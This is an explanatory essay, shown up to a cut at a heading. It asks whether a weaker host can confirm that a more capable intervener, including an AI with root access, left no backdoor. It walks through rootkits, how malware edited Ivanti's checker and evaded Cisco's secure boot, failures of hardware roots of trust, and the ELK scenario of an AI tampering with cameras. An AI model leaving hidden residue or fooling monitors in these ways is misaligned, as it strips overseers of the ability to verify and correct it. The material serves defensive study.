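# Whether a less capable host can verify that a more capable intervener left nothing behind

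## The question, and what a check after the fact can rest on

A company's web server keeps crashing. The owner asks an AI system to fix it and gives it root access, which is authority to read and change everything the operating system controls. The AI works for an hour, the crashes stop, and it hands the access back. The owner then runs a security scan, which finds nothing.

The clean result may mean that the AI left nothing behind, or that it left something the scan could not find. Engineers have had the same doubt after human break-ins for decades, and a few terms cover both situations. The *host* is the system that someone intervened in, and the people and tools responsible for it. The *intervener* is the agent, human or AI, that controlled the host for a time and then withdrew. *Residue* is anything the intervener left that still gives it or others influence. It is often a *backdoor*,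 a hidden feature that gives access or control to whoever knows its trigger.

The problem gets harder when there is a *capability gap*, meaning that the intervener has more computing power than the host's defenders, knows of flaws they don't know about, or can build things they cannot understand. Can any check that the weaker party runs afterwards show that the stronger party left nothing behind? This became a practical question in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three answers are worth testing. The first is that a check may be trustworthy when it relies on something the intervener could not reach. The second is that it may be trustworthy when *independent verifiers* agree, meaning checkers that the intervener presumably did not corrupt in the same way. The third is that no later check is trustworthy,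 and only *prior restriction*, a limit set beforehand on what the intervener can change, helps.

### Why the scan may be worthless

A scanner, like other ordinary programs, gets its lists of files and running processes from the kernel, the core of the operating system, rather than reading the disk itself. Grizzard, Levine and Owen (2004), in *Re-establishing Trust in Compromised Systems*, studied how attackers tamper with these results on Linux. The kernel keeps a table with the address of the code that handles each type of request. An attacker with root access can change an entry to point to their own code, which leaves certain names out of the results. Software that makes a system misreport itself in this way is called a *rootkit*.

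In their demonstration, they installed a rootkit called knark on a test machine and used it to hide a program, rootme, in a system folder. They then listed the folder with a clean copy of the listing tool, run from a read-only CD. The tool didn't show rootme, because the kernel it relied on gave it a false answer. Next they copied the original request-handling code from a trustworthy kernel image, loaded it into the running system and made the system use it. When they ran the same tool again, it showed rootme. They got the same kind of result with two other rootkits, one of which an intruder had installed on a machine that Georgia Tech had set out as bait.

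A check's *root of trust* is the component whose output it relies on without verifying. The root of trust for the server owner's scan is the kernel, which the AI fully controlled for an hour.

Grizzard and colleagues restored correct reporting from inside a corrupted machine, but their tool needs some part of the system to remain intact in order to run as intended. They vouch for the method only where the defender understands how the rootkit installed itself. For a rootkit of unknown extent, they propose working from outside the machine.

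### Where residue can sit

| Place | Example of residue | What a scan run on the machine can show |
|---|---|---|
| Files and scheduled tasks | A daily task that downloads a backdoor again after someone deletes it | The task, unless a rootkit hides it |
| Accounts and settings | An extra administrator; a firewall rule that admits one outside address | The entry, which may look like ordinary administration |
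| Kernel and memory | Altered request handling; a backdoor that never touches the disk | Little of value, since the scan depends on the kernel |
| Firmware and other layers beneath the operating system | An implant that reinstalls malware on a fresh system | Usually nothing |
| Data and AI models | A changed record; a model with a trigger hidden in its weights | That the file exists, but not whether its content is right |
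| Backups and other machines | A copy of the malware in last month's backup | Nothing |
| Secrets copied out | Passwords, private keys, customer data | Nothing |

*Firmware* is software stored in a device's own chips, which runs before or beneath the operating system. *Rootkit*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attackers' techniques, places rootkits at every level from ordinary programs down to system firmware, and a second entry adds the firmware of attached devices. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, cites two real-world examples, LoJax and MoonBounce. Both toolkits sit in the computer's startup firmware and bring malware back after the owner has cleaned the operating system. Firmware is at least stored in a physical chip, so an engineer who reads that chip with separate equipment has some chance of finding the change.

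Copied secrets are different because copying a key leaves the original unchanged and puts the copy on someone else's computer. A log might record the copying, but an intervener with root access can edit the log. So no scan of the machine can show that nobody took its passwords. Grizzard and colleagues concede that stolen data is often the most damaging part of a break-in and that their method does nothing about it. The only remedy is to assume the theft and replace every secret the intervener could have read. This works for secrets the owner can change, such as passwords, but not for a stolen customer list.

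### Searching, comparing and rebuilding

Anyone searching for residue needs some idea of what its signs look like. *Why Can't I Clean a Hacked Machine?*, a support page that the server software maker cPanel revised in July 2026, points out that a Linux server might hold 100,000 files owned by the root account. If three of them were backdoors, the owner would struggle to identify them. Rootkit scanners look mainly for malware that has already been catalogued, and malware authors routinely download the scanners to learn how to evade them. In cPanel's view, the only safe conclusions after a root-level break-in are that an attacker got into the server and may still be there. Proving the server clean would require knowing every action that ever took place on it.

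Comparing means checking the host against a *reference copy*, a record of the correct state kept where the intervener could not change it. The checker doesn't need to know what residue looks like, because any difference counts. Tripwire, an early example, takes a hash of each file (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents) while the system is still in good order and checks the files against those fingerprints later. The intervener must also be unable to tamper with the way the checker reads the present state. Grizzard and colleagues point out that a rootkit can defeat Tripwire by corrupting the reporting tools through which Tripwire reads the files. *Attestation*, in which a device gives a verifier evidence of what software it holds, has the same difficulty, because the device under suspicion helps to produce the evidence.

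In *Killing the Rootkit* (2014), Shane Macaulay of the security firm IOActive makes the most confident claim of the cases compared here. His method requires a complete list of everything that can run on the machine now and the expected fingerprint of each item, rather than the history that cPanel asks for. It works from a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual computers inside one physical computer. A person with root access to just one of those virtual computers cannot normally touch the hypervisor. The hypervisor takes a snapshot of the virtual computer's memory. A program then searches the snapshot for page tables, the structures a processor uses to find each process's memory, which reveals even processes missing from the operating system's own list. The program hashes what it has found and compares the hashes with known good values.

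Macaulay concludes that this will detect any rootkit. He was describing his employer's product, and the claim is too strong, but he is right that a check of present state can work without a history. The check still depends on the hypervisor being uncompromised. Macaulay notes that breaking out of a virtual machine takes a rare and valuable exploit, and that verification at the level of the physical machine is extremely complicated. The rarity of such exploits is a fair defence against most human intruders, but they may not be rare for an intervener that finds unknown flaws better than the defenders do.

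Comparison is also harder when the owner invited the intervener in. Every difference a burglar leaves is suspect, but the AI that repaired the server was supposed to change things. The comparison produces a list of alterations that includes the repair, and somebody still has to read each one and decide whether it does only what it should.

To *rebuild* a system is to replace its contents from a reference copy instead of searching it for what was left behind. *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends rebuilding whenever an attacker gained administrator-level access or the extent of the infection is in doubt. An AI with root access had at least that level of access, regardless of what it did.

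A rebuild can be trusted only if every input comes from somewhere the attacker could not touch, as *Respond and rebuild*, a developer's course page, states. That means using a fresh system image from the provider, building the application again from its source, and replacing every secret. Data is harder to restore safely. CISA's *Rebuild Compromised Host* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency, warns that files saved from the affected machine can carry the compromise to the new one. An older backup may not avoid this, since, as Souppaya and Scarfone note, a backup may contain the malware too. Reinstalling the operating system also leaves the firmware unchanged. For the owner of the crashing server, rebuilding it as it was before the AI intervened brings back the crashes.

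### What a clean result is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that a machine contains residue even though it passed the check. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 20% chance that the AI left residue. Suppose also that the check finds residue 90% of the time when it is there and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such repairs, 200 leave residue, and the check misses 20 of them. The other 800 leave none, and all pass. So 820 machines pass, and 20 of those, about 2.4%, contain residue.

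If the check finds residue only 10% of the time when it is present, it misses 180 of the 200 cases. Those 180 are about 18% of the 980 clean results, so a clean result lowers the owner's estimate only from 20% to about 18%. With p for the prior chance of residue and d for the detection rate, the chance that residue remains after a clean result is p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

The assumption about false alarms favors the weak check. If that check also raised an alarm on 10% of untouched machines, a clean result would leave the owner's estimate at exactly 20%, because an alarm would be equally likely whether or not there was anything to find.

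The result depends on d, which nobody knows. A vendor can measure how often its scanner catches known malware, but the owner needs to know how often it catches what this intervener would choose to leave. An intervener with its own copy of the scanner can keep revising its work until the scanner passes it. A second scan helps only if it catches some of what the first missed. If two checks each catch 90% and their misses are unrelated, passing both lowers the probability of residue to about 0.25%. If the second misses everything the first missed, the probability stays at 2.4%. A rebuild doesn't depend on anyone's ability to detect residue, because it lowers the chance that residue is there at all, at least in the layers it replaces.

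### The guarded vault

Alignment theory, the study of how to get AI systems to do what people intend, has a version of this problem. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a diamond in a building whose sensors and machinery are too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted picture a person would approve. A person could follow some of these sequences, but many are too complicated. One of those might protect the diamond, while another might swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera and produce an equally good picture.

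Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to add cameras, including cameras that watch other cameras. They do not rely on this because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated system, and they want a method that holds in the worst case. They also consider sending a person to look, but note that in the worst case the AI incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report. This does not prove that more sensors would fail. Whether they suffice in a given case is an empirical question, which the report deliberately sets aside.

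Their own proposal is to question the AI. If it predicted correctly what a tampered camera would show, then in some sense it knows about the tampering, and people could train an added component, a "reporter", to answer questions from that knowledge. But people can supply correct training answers only for situations they understand. In all of those situations, a reporter that gives true answers and one that gives the answers a person would believe after watching the video respond identically, so the training cannot distinguish between them. Their answers differ only when people cannot detect the tampering, which is when the owner needs the reporter. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions, describes two worlds with the same camera picture, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A reporter that imitates human belief gives the same answer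 in both.

Later work tries to detect tampering without relying on what people can see. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the reason a model normally predicts a diamond on camera, then testing whether a new prediction arises for the same reason. This requires a formal account of what counts as an explanation, which the centre did not yet have. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) introduced four text datasets to test whether a detector can distinguish real successes from cases where someone has manipulated all the measurements together. Both the detection techniques and the datasets had considerable room for improvement, according to the paper.

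The vault's owner judges a plan before the AI carries it out and can still examine the AI's predictions. The server's owner has less to go on, because the intervener has left and taken its knowledge with it. The Alignment Research Center expects a backdoor in an AI model to be radically easier to recognise when someone uses it, with the triggering input available, than to find while the model is at rest. A check after the fact is usually the harder kind. Unlike a diamond, though, a file can have a reference copy, and comparing the two byte by byte settles whether the file has changed.

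### Three gaps that defeat different checks

A host with less computing power than the intervener, or less time to think, can search and still miss what was left behind. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find by looking. A saboteur thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and uses number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 90 and 17, sees no sign of those, and passes the camera. The observer would have understood flaw 9 and, with enough time, would have found it. Sometimes no realistic amount of time is enough. If the saboteur encrypts a message, for example, an equally clever observer would need an exponentially long search to read it. Greater computing power also makes comparing file hashes less reliable if it lets the intervener construct a different file with the same hash. Comparing complete copies avoids that risk.

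An intervener that knows of flaws people haven't discovered poses a different problem. In the report's example, the AI exploits a fact about transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless, through physics that people have not worked out. An observer checking the list of a hundred flaws would never find this one because it isn't on the list. This gap in knowledge also undermines the barriers that protect other checks, including Macaulay's hypervisor. Rebuilding the system reinstalls the flaw, so the intervener can get back in the same way.

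If the intervener can build things the host cannot understand, review can fail even when nothing is hidden. The host may have every line of the repaired code, or every weight of a model, and still be unable to say what it will do. Christiano and colleagues expect that biologists might one day rely on protein models while knowing only that their predictions are correct. The host can still use comparison to check the parts that should not have changed, but not to judge the new part. A rebuild would remove the new part, along with its benefits.

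### Four questions for every case

Break-ins, proofs, protocols and laboratory experiments are hard to compare, so we ask the same four questions about each. What did the intervener control? Where did the check run from? What did the check assume? What did it establish?

In the knark demonstration, the rootkit controlled how the kernel handled requests. The check ran on the same machine, with tools from a read-only CD. It relied on the rest of the kernel still working and on the defenders knowing how the rootkit operated. It established that one hidden file was there.

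## Ivanti and Cisco network devices: checks inside and outside the intruder's reach

Security agencies faced the server owner's problem between 2023 and 2026, when intruders took control of two families of network devices. Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway through which remote staff log in to their organisation's network. Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) is a firewall, which controls what traffic may enter a network, and it often serves as a login gateway too. The owner of either device works through menus and a restricted set of commands and rarely sees the software underneath, so an intruder with root access can soon know more about the device than its owner does.

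Ivanti relied on a program that runs on the device. Intruders got past it, but they had to make it give a false result. Cisco's newer models verify their own start-up software, beginning from hardware that an intruder cannot easily rewrite. Intruders got past this check by simply avoiding it.

### Ivanti's checker and what it missed

Like Tripwire, Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool compares the hashes of a device's files with the correct hashes in a signed list called a manifest. It reports files that don't match or aren't listed. The device contains an internal version of the tool. TechTarget reported that Ivanti released an external version in January 2024, after attackers had manipulated the internal one. The name "external" is a little misleading, because an administrator loads a fresh copy of the tool onto the suspect device and runs it there.

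The security firm Volexity discovered the break-ins in early December 2023, when it noticed an intruder moving between machines on a customer's network. The intruders had run commands without logging in by combining flaws that Ivanti didn't know about. They then installed web shells, small pages that run whatever commands a remote visitor sends.

CISA, the FBI and agencies from four other countries warned in *Threat Actors Exploit Multiple Vulnerabilities in Ivanti Connect Secure*, a February 2024 advisory, that the checker was not sufficient to detect a compromise. Both versions had failed in several investigations. Investigators found web shells on devices where the checker had reported no mismatched files. They also found that intruders had overwritten files, changed file dates and remounted part of the disk to return the device to a clean state. A comparison of the device's present state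 cannot reveal an intruder who has already removed the traces, perhaps after copying the device's passwords.

CISA also ran a laboratory test on the virtual version of the gateway, which customers install on their own servers. Its researchers kept root access through factory resets and upgrades while the checker reported a clean installation. Their implant was on an encrypted part of the disk, so an administrator could rule it out only by decrypting that part and comparing it with a clean installation, which CISA said was not easy at the time. The researchers also recovered the passwords of domain administrator accounts, which control an organisation's whole Windows network. The agencies advised owners to assume that a sophisticated intruder might leave a rootkit that survives a reset, and that it might lie dormant for any length of time.

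Ivanti disputed that this could happen to a customer. Nobody had seen the technique outside CISA's laboratory, and Ivanti believed that an attacker who tried it remotely would lose the connection to the device and fail to gain lasting access. It also said that neither it nor its partners knew of any intruder who had kept access after both the security updates and a factory reset.

This is some reason to doubt that the laboratory technique would have worked unmodified in the field. But the checker also missed web shells in real investigations, and a better attacker might find a way around the dropped connection. The absence of known survivors is weaker evidence than it seems, because people had searched for them partly with this same checker, although investigators also examined memory and disks.

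CISA and Ivanti disagreed less about factory resets than the dispute suggests. CISA had tested the virtual version, and Ivanti was by then telling owners of virtual gateways to install a new copy because resets on them had not worked consistently. A factory reset restores the software from a copy on the device itself, which the intruder could reach.

CISA still recommended running the updated external checker that Ivanti had just released. This is consistent with its warning, because an alarm from the tool is good evidence that something is wrong, even though a clean result is only weak evidence that the device is safe. Ivanti describes the tool as a snapshot that concentrates on known attack methods, and acknowledges that it may not detect an intruder who has restored the device to a clean state.

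### Malware that edited the checker

CISA's *MAR-25993211-r1.v1 Ivanti Connect Secure (RESURGE)* (2025) analyses malware from a gateway at a critical infrastructure organisation. The intruders had entered through a newer flaw. The malware, RESURGE, contained commands that stopped the scanning scripts from counting mismatched or new files. It could also add the hashes of its altered files to the manifest and re-sign it with its own key.

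A signature shows that someone with a particular private key approved a file, and the checker tests it with the matching public key. On this device the public key was in the same folder as the manifest, so the malware could replace both, and the checker would then accept the intruder's signature. CISA also found commands that changed the start-up image. Ivanti had encrypted that image, but the device has to decrypt it to start, so the decryption key was on the device too.

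Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, had described attacks through the same flaw in January 2025. Some intruders blocked upgrades and displayed a false progress bar, so administrators believed the device had moved to new software. Ivanti said its checker flagged intruders in those attacks on the day they acted. Both accounts can be true, because the checker can catch an intruder who has not yet altered it or who alters it badly.

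A year earlier, CISA had concluded that if a device's software can modify the tool that validates it, the owner can establish a root of trust only by returning the device to its maker. Such a return is a small-scale version of the physical replacement that the United States attempted with all the equipment in its Moscow embassy. For future purchases, CISA advised choosing products that the owner can restore from trusted media.

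### Cisco's firewalls and the code that starts first

In May 2025 several governments' incident responders asked Cisco to help investigate attacks on its ASA 5500-X firewalls. Cisco (2025) reported that the intruders had exploited previously unknown flaws, switched off logging, intercepted administrators' commands and crashed devices to prevent diagnosis. On some devices they had also rewritten ROMMON, the program that runs first when the device starts. On 25 September CISA issued an emergency directive, *ED 25-03*, to US federal civilian agencies. It described an intruder who altered read-only memory to persist through reboots and upgrades. Despite its name, that memory was rewritable on these devices.

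*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), by the British National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), analyses the malware. RayInitiator is a bootkit, malware that takes control before the operating system loads. It alters each later boot stage in memory as that stage starts, and finally the main firewall program. It survives an upgrade because it alters the genuine new software the next time that software loads.

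LINE VIPER then runs inside the firewall program and hides the intruder's work. An earlier tool from the same campaign had switched logging off, which an administrator might notice. LINE VIPER suppresses only selected log messages and keeps its recordings of network traffic out of the list that administrators see. NCSC published no hashes that other defenders could search for, because the intruders had made each copy specific to its victim.

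CISA moved part of the check off the device. Agencies had until the end of the next day to have their public-facing ASA hardware write out a copy of its memory (a core dump) and to send that copy to CISA for analysis. In its later *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities*, CISA offered a scanner that searches such dumps for RayInitiator. Verification had also failed without an intruder's involvement. CISA had learned that several organisations believed they had installed the necessary updates when they had not.

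Malware on the firewall cannot tamper with a program on CISA's computers. But the suspect firewall still writes the memory dump, so the result depends on whether its software copies the memory accurately. Nothing in the published analyses suggests that this malware falsified dumps, but an intruder who already intercepts commands could try to do so by intercepting the one that creates the dump.

Cisco's repair had a similar weakness. On older models without the newer start-up protection, the fixed software, when it first runs, checks the start-up code (ROMMON) and removes the known implant. But on an infected device the altered ROMMON runs before the fixed software, so the repair relied on this particular implant not interfering. Cisco also told owners of suspect devices to treat every setting as untrusted and to replace all passwords, certificates and keys.

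Cisco had seen successful attacks on six models, the 5512-X, 5515-X, 5525-X, 5545-X, 5555-X and 5585-X. All six lacked two protections, Secure Boot and Trust Anchors. Cisco had seen no compromise of the smaller 5506-X, 5508-X and 5516-X, or of any model in the newer Firepower and Secure Firewall ranges, all of which had both protections. CISA said that Secure Boot on the Firepower devices would detect the alteration of read-only memory that CISA had identified.

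### How secure boot and measured boot work

*Secure boot* starts from a piece of code that the intruder cannot replace and extends trust from there, one program at a time.

1. When the power comes on, the processor runs a first stage from memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture. In some designs a separate chip verifies the first program before the processor may run it. This stage contains the maker's public key, or a hash of it.
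2. The first stage reads the next program, the boot loader, and tests its signature. If the signature is invalid, the device refuses to run it.
3. The boot loader tests the kernel in the same way before handing over control, and the kernel may go on to test other programs.

An intruder with root access can overwrite the boot loader but cannot sign the new version without the maker's private key, so the device rejects it at the next start. The root of trust is the first boot stage, and the check also depends on the maker keeping its key secret.

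*Measured boot* records what starts instead of refusing to start it. Each stage hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to a *trusted platform module* (TPM), a separate security chip. The TPM doesn't keep these hashes in a list that software could edit. It has registers that begin at a fixed value when the machine starts, and software can change a boot register only by mixing in another hash:

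new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the correct boot loader is B and the correct kernel is K. The register goes from 0 to r₁ = H(0 ‖ H(B)), and then to r₂ = H(r₁ ‖ H(K)). If an intruder has replaced B with B′, the first stage records the hash of B′ before B′ runs. B′ can then send the TPM any measurements. But to bring the register to r₂, it would need to find an input that hashes to r₂, and nobody knows how to do this for a sound hash function.

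A verifier on another computer sends the device a random number. The TPM signs that number together with its register values, using a private key that is meant never to leave the chip. The random number prevents the device from replaying an old answer. The verifier checks the signature and compares the values with those of a known good machine. This form of attestation relies on trusted hardware, and Gligor and Woo later designed a protocol intended to work without it.

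With measured boot, a verifier outside the suspect machine compares the machine's boot measurements with known correct values, so software on the machine can't alter the comparison. But the verifier needs to know the correct values for every legitimate combination of software, and these change with each update.

Both methods identify the code that started, but neither shows that the code is safe. A seriously flawed boot loader can have a valid signature. In 2023 the security firm ESET described BlackLotus, malware that got past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines by bringing along an old Microsoft boot loader that was correctly signed but known to be flawed. Both methods also generally reveal little about what happens in memory after start-up, and they often don't cover settings and data, because these have to change in normal use.

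### The implant that secure boot did not stop

On 23 April 2026 Cisco (2026) announced that the same intruders had an implant that survived the upgrade to the September 2025 fixes. It affected seven series of Firepower and Secure Firewall devices, which Cisco had listed the previous autumn as having Secure Boot. The old 5500-X models were unaffected. CISA (2026) and the British agency published an analysis of the implant, FIRESTARTER, and warned that it let intruders return without exploiting the original flaws again.

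Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, describes FIRESTARTER as working from within the memory of the main firewall program. During an orderly restart, it saved a copy of itself and added an entry to a list of programs the device runs at start-up. Once running again, it restored the original list and deleted its program file. None of these steps requires breaking a signature check, because the maker's start-up code could be genuine and still load an operating system that followed an altered list. Between restarts, comparing that list with a reference copy would have shown no difference.

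Disconnecting the power removed the implant, because it bypassed the software that the intruder controlled and cut the power before the implant could save itself. The device's own shutdown and restart commands go through that software, and they did not remove the implant.

CISA had found FIRESTARTER on a Firepower device at a federal civilian agency. According to The Record, CISA had detected suspicious connections on the device through its monitoring programme, and a forensic examination then revealed the malware. The intruders had used it to regain access in March 2026. As in Volexity's Ivanti case, the first warning came from network activity.

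*CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network* (Paganini, 2026) dates the infection to September 2025. On 5 November 2025, when Cisco last revised its statement that it had seen no compromise on models with Secure Boot, this device had carried the implant for more than a month. A reader could easily have taken Cisco's statement about what it had observed to mean that no such compromise had happened.

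As a test, Cisco now offered a command, run on the firewall, that looks for a process with the implant's name. It warned that the name could change, so the command could miss the implant. A week later Cisco added instructions for recognising false alarms, because a legitimate process of the same name sometimes got stuck. Cisco Talos called the file names it published "somewhat brittle" indicators.

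US authorities did not make removal depend on that test. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services for federal use, ordered providers to unplug the listed devices by 29 April, including those that showed no sign of compromise. Federal agencies had until 30 April (SecurityWeek, 2026). The updated directive also called for memory dumps from Firepower and Secure Firewall devices. The original directive had required only software updates for Firepower devices running Cisco's newer firewall software.

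Cisco preferred a reimage, or fresh installation of the software, and warned that cutting the power could corrupt the disk. The updated version of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities impacting Cisco ASA and FTD devices* (2025) also recommended reimaging. Unplugging removes FIRESTARTER but would not remove an implant that kept a permanent copy on disk. Unplugging also erases the evidence in memory, and in 2025 CISA had told agencies to disconnect compromised devices from the network without powering them off. Reimaging removes more, provided the code that carries it out is sound. Secure boot gives the owner some reason to trust the early stages from which the reinstallation begins.

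In each of the checks below, the intruder had extensive control of the device's software.

| Check | Where it ran | What it assumed | What it established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivanti's checker | On the suspect device | The intruder had not altered the scanner, the manifest or the system beneath them | An alarm pointed to a changed or added file; a clean result established little |
| CISA's memory analysis | On CISA's computers, from a dump that the suspect device wrote | The dump was faithful, and the malware resembled known samples | Whether the dump showed signs of known malware |
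| Secure boot | On the device, starting from protected hardware | Sound hardware, a secret signing key and no usable flaw in signed code | That the start-up code carried a valid signature |
| Network monitoring | On other equipment | The intruder was active, and the activity stood out | That intruders were inside particular networks |

### How hardware roots of trust have failed

The FIRESTARTER intruders did not need to attack the start-up hardware, but it too can be compromised. In 2019 the firm Red Balloon Security showed that an attacker with root access could defeat Secure Boot on many Cisco products by rewriting the stored configuration of the chip that enforces it. Although the chip was separate from the main processor, software on that processor could still change what the chip did. Cisco issued fixes.

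PKfail was a failure to keep a key secret. On an ordinary PC, the Platform Key is the top key in Secure Boot, and whoever has its private half can change which signatures the machine accepts. In July 2024, the firmware security company Binarly reported that hundreds of models from several makers had shipped with a test Platform Key from the firmware supplier AMI. The key's certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST", and its private half had leaked onto a public website. An attacker who had both the leaked key and administrator access to the machine could install start-up malware that Secure Boot accepted as legitimate.

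In early 2025 Google researchers disclosed that they could forge microcode updates for several generations of AMD processors. Microcode is the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out some of its instructions, and AMD signs updates to it so that processors will reject anyone else's. AMD's signature check used an unsuitable hash function, with a key that a public standards document had printed as an example. In one demonstration, the researchers made the processor's random number instruction always return 4. An attacker needed administrator access to the physical machine's operating system, not just control of a virtual machine running on it. The forged microcode disappeared when the power went off, and AMD released a fix.

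Later that year academic teams published three physical attacks on *secure enclaves*, areas of memory that the processor encrypts so that even the operating system cannot read them. Cloud customers use enclaves to run programs on computers they don't control, and rely on signed reports from the processor to confirm what is running. All three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, used hardware inserted between the processor and its memory. The parts cost about 50 dollars for Battering RAM and less than 1,000 for the others. The attacks required physical access to the server and control of its operating system. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that sign the processor's reports, which made it possible to forge reports that a distant verifier would accept. Intel and AMD answered that they had not designed the enclaves to resist such physical attacks.

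### When the intervener is better at finding flaws

These failures differ a great deal for a remote AI with root access, which already has the access that the Red Balloon, PKfail and AMD attacks needed. It would still need the relevant knowledge, but some of that was public. The PKfail key was on a public website, and AMD's example key was in a published document. The first affected AMD processors went on sale in 2017, about eight years before the flaw was disclosed. An intervener that can read and test far more than its host might find the next such mistake before the host does.

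The enclave attacks require someone to open a machine and put hardware inside it, so a remote AI would need a person's help, however skilled it is with software. But that person might not need to reach the host's machine. If a verifier accepts reports from any genuine processor of a certain type, an attacker can use a key taken from one processor to sign false reports about a computer somewhere else. The verifier can reduce this risk by accepting reports only from a specific processor it registered in advance.

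The formula for a clean result shows how much the intervener's ability matters. Suppose again that the owner thinks there is a 20% chance of residue, this time in the start-up code. Suppose also that a hardware check always finds it unless the intervener knows a flaw that defeats the check, and that an intervener who knows such a flaw will use it. If the owner thinks there is a 1% chance that the intervener knows one, a clean result lowers the probability of residue to about 0.25%. If the owner puts that chance at 50%, the same result lowers the probability only to about 11%.

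Some roots of trust deserve less doubt than others. A memory chip with no circuit for rewriting it keeps its contents whatever software the intervener runs, although any flaw in those contents is also permanent. Software also can't override a power switch that physically breaks the circuit. A rewritable chip that accepts only signed updates is a weaker barrier, because it depends on nobody having found a way around the signature check. The host can reasonably prefer a root of trust that does very little, because it gives the intervener less to exploit.

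The host also has more time than the intervener did. After withdrawing, the intervener can no longer adapt its residue to a new check unless the residue restores its access. Using residue may create traffic that other equipment can detect, and network monitoring exploited this. Monitoring doesn't help with an implant that sends no traffic, but evidence kept elsewhere might. If an agency saved a faithful memory dump in September 2025, its analysts could search it the following April for an implant that nobody knew about when they made the copy.

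## The United States embassy in Moscow: replacing everything and searching at home

CISA's analysts had to rely on a memory dump produced by the suspect firewall itself. In 1984 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, avoided that problem by secretly moving about 11 tons of suspect equipment from the American embassy in Moscow to Maryland and searching it there. The operation, Project GUNMAN, found Soviet listening devices in electric typewriters, and the oldest device had been operating for about eight years.

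### The warning and the exchange

*Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki 2012), the NSA's history of the project, traces it to August 1983, when the agency learned that an allied government had found an implant in equipment at its own embassy. Maneki doesn't name the ally, but it was France, according to Crypto Museum, a website on the history of cipher machines.

NSA analysts found that the implant was wireless, that the Soviets could control it remotely, and that a person without technical training could install it quickly. They concluded that there were probably others like it, because making its parts took a large modern industry. If the Soviets put this much effort into bugging an American ally, they presumably did the same to the United States.

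President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and very few people knew of it. The ambassador learned of it from a handwritten note and told his staff that they were getting a communications upgrade. The NSA wanted to prevent the Soviets from interfering. It also wanted to protect its people, because the Soviets had poisoned or otherwise injured foreign technicians who investigated bugs in their embassies.

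Walter Deeley, the NSA's head of communications security, gave his staff 100 days to replace almost everything in the embassy that plugged into a wall socket. The embassy had no central inventory, and the diagrams the NSA obtained often didn't match the machines. Before shipping the new equipment, NSA staff X-rayed each item and took it apart to create a record for comparison when it came back for inspection. They sealed items in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, put microscopic marks on the staples of the crates, and fitted the trailers with sensors that recorded when anyone opened the door. About 10 tons of equipment went into the embassy. The Soviets had cut the power to the elevator, officially for maintenance, so people carried most of the equipment up and down the stairs.

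The replacement was not quite complete because the embassy needed 250 IBM Selectric typewriters and the NSA could get only 50. It put those in the most sensitive offices and left the rest of the old typewriters in place.

### An extra coil

About 25 people searched the returned equipment six days a week, partly in trailers. They looked over each item, X-rayed it and compared the X-rays with those of a known standard. Deeley offered $5,000 to whoever found a bug. The bug was not in the cipher machines, where many of the searchers had expected to find it.

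On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician working alone noticed an extra coil on the power switch of a Selectric typewriter. He X-rayed the whole machine and saw more circuits. The next morning his colleagues argued over whether he had found a bug, since some typewriters had a memory that could explain extra circuits. They were persuaded because so many of the circuits were inside a metal bar running the length of the machine. The owner of the repaired server would have the same difficulty telling whether something unfamiliar was planted or legitimate. The NSA's engineers could at least take apart a bugged typewriter and an ordinary one side by side and compare every piece.

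Six of the 44 typewriters that came back contained implants. The NSA then taught inspectors from other agencies what to look for, and they found seven more at the embassy and three at the American consulate in Leningrad.

### Why inspections in Moscow had failed

A Selectric prints with a ball that turns and tilts to bring the right character to the paper. Small metal arms control the ball, and each character requires its own combination of arm movements. The Soviets replaced six of the arms with copies that had magnets in their tips. Sensors in the hollow bar picked up the movements, and a transmitter sent the data to a nearby listening post in short radio bursts.

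American inspectors had been looking for such transmissions with equipment, some of it dating from the 1950s. The bursts ended before the older instruments could register them, and the Soviets had placed them in the same frequency band as their television stations. The Soviets could also turn the implants off by radio when inspectors were in the building. These searches relied on the implant to emit a detectable signal, much as a scan on a compromised server relies on the kernel to return accurate information. An X-ray shows an implant's metal and wiring even when it is switched off.

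Inspectors X-rayed typewriters in Moscow in 1978. The technician assumed that any modification would be in the power supply, so he examined only the motor, the switch and the starting capacitor. According to Maneki, the implants then ran on batteries, which left those parts unchanged. (She also dates the shipment of the first mains-powered implant to November 1977, so this may not explain every miss.) For a battery-powered implant, the detection rate d in the formula for a clean result was zero, so a clean result was no evidence that the embassy was free of them. The coil that a technician spotted in 1984 was on the power switch, one of the parts examined in 1978, which the Soviets needed to modify only for the improved, mains-powered implants.

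The 1978 team found a better clue, an antenna hidden in the embassy's chimney, but the intelligence agencies never worked out what it was for. John Bainbridge, an engineer on that inspection, recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that nobody understood the attack on the typewriters for another six years.

### What made the search succeed

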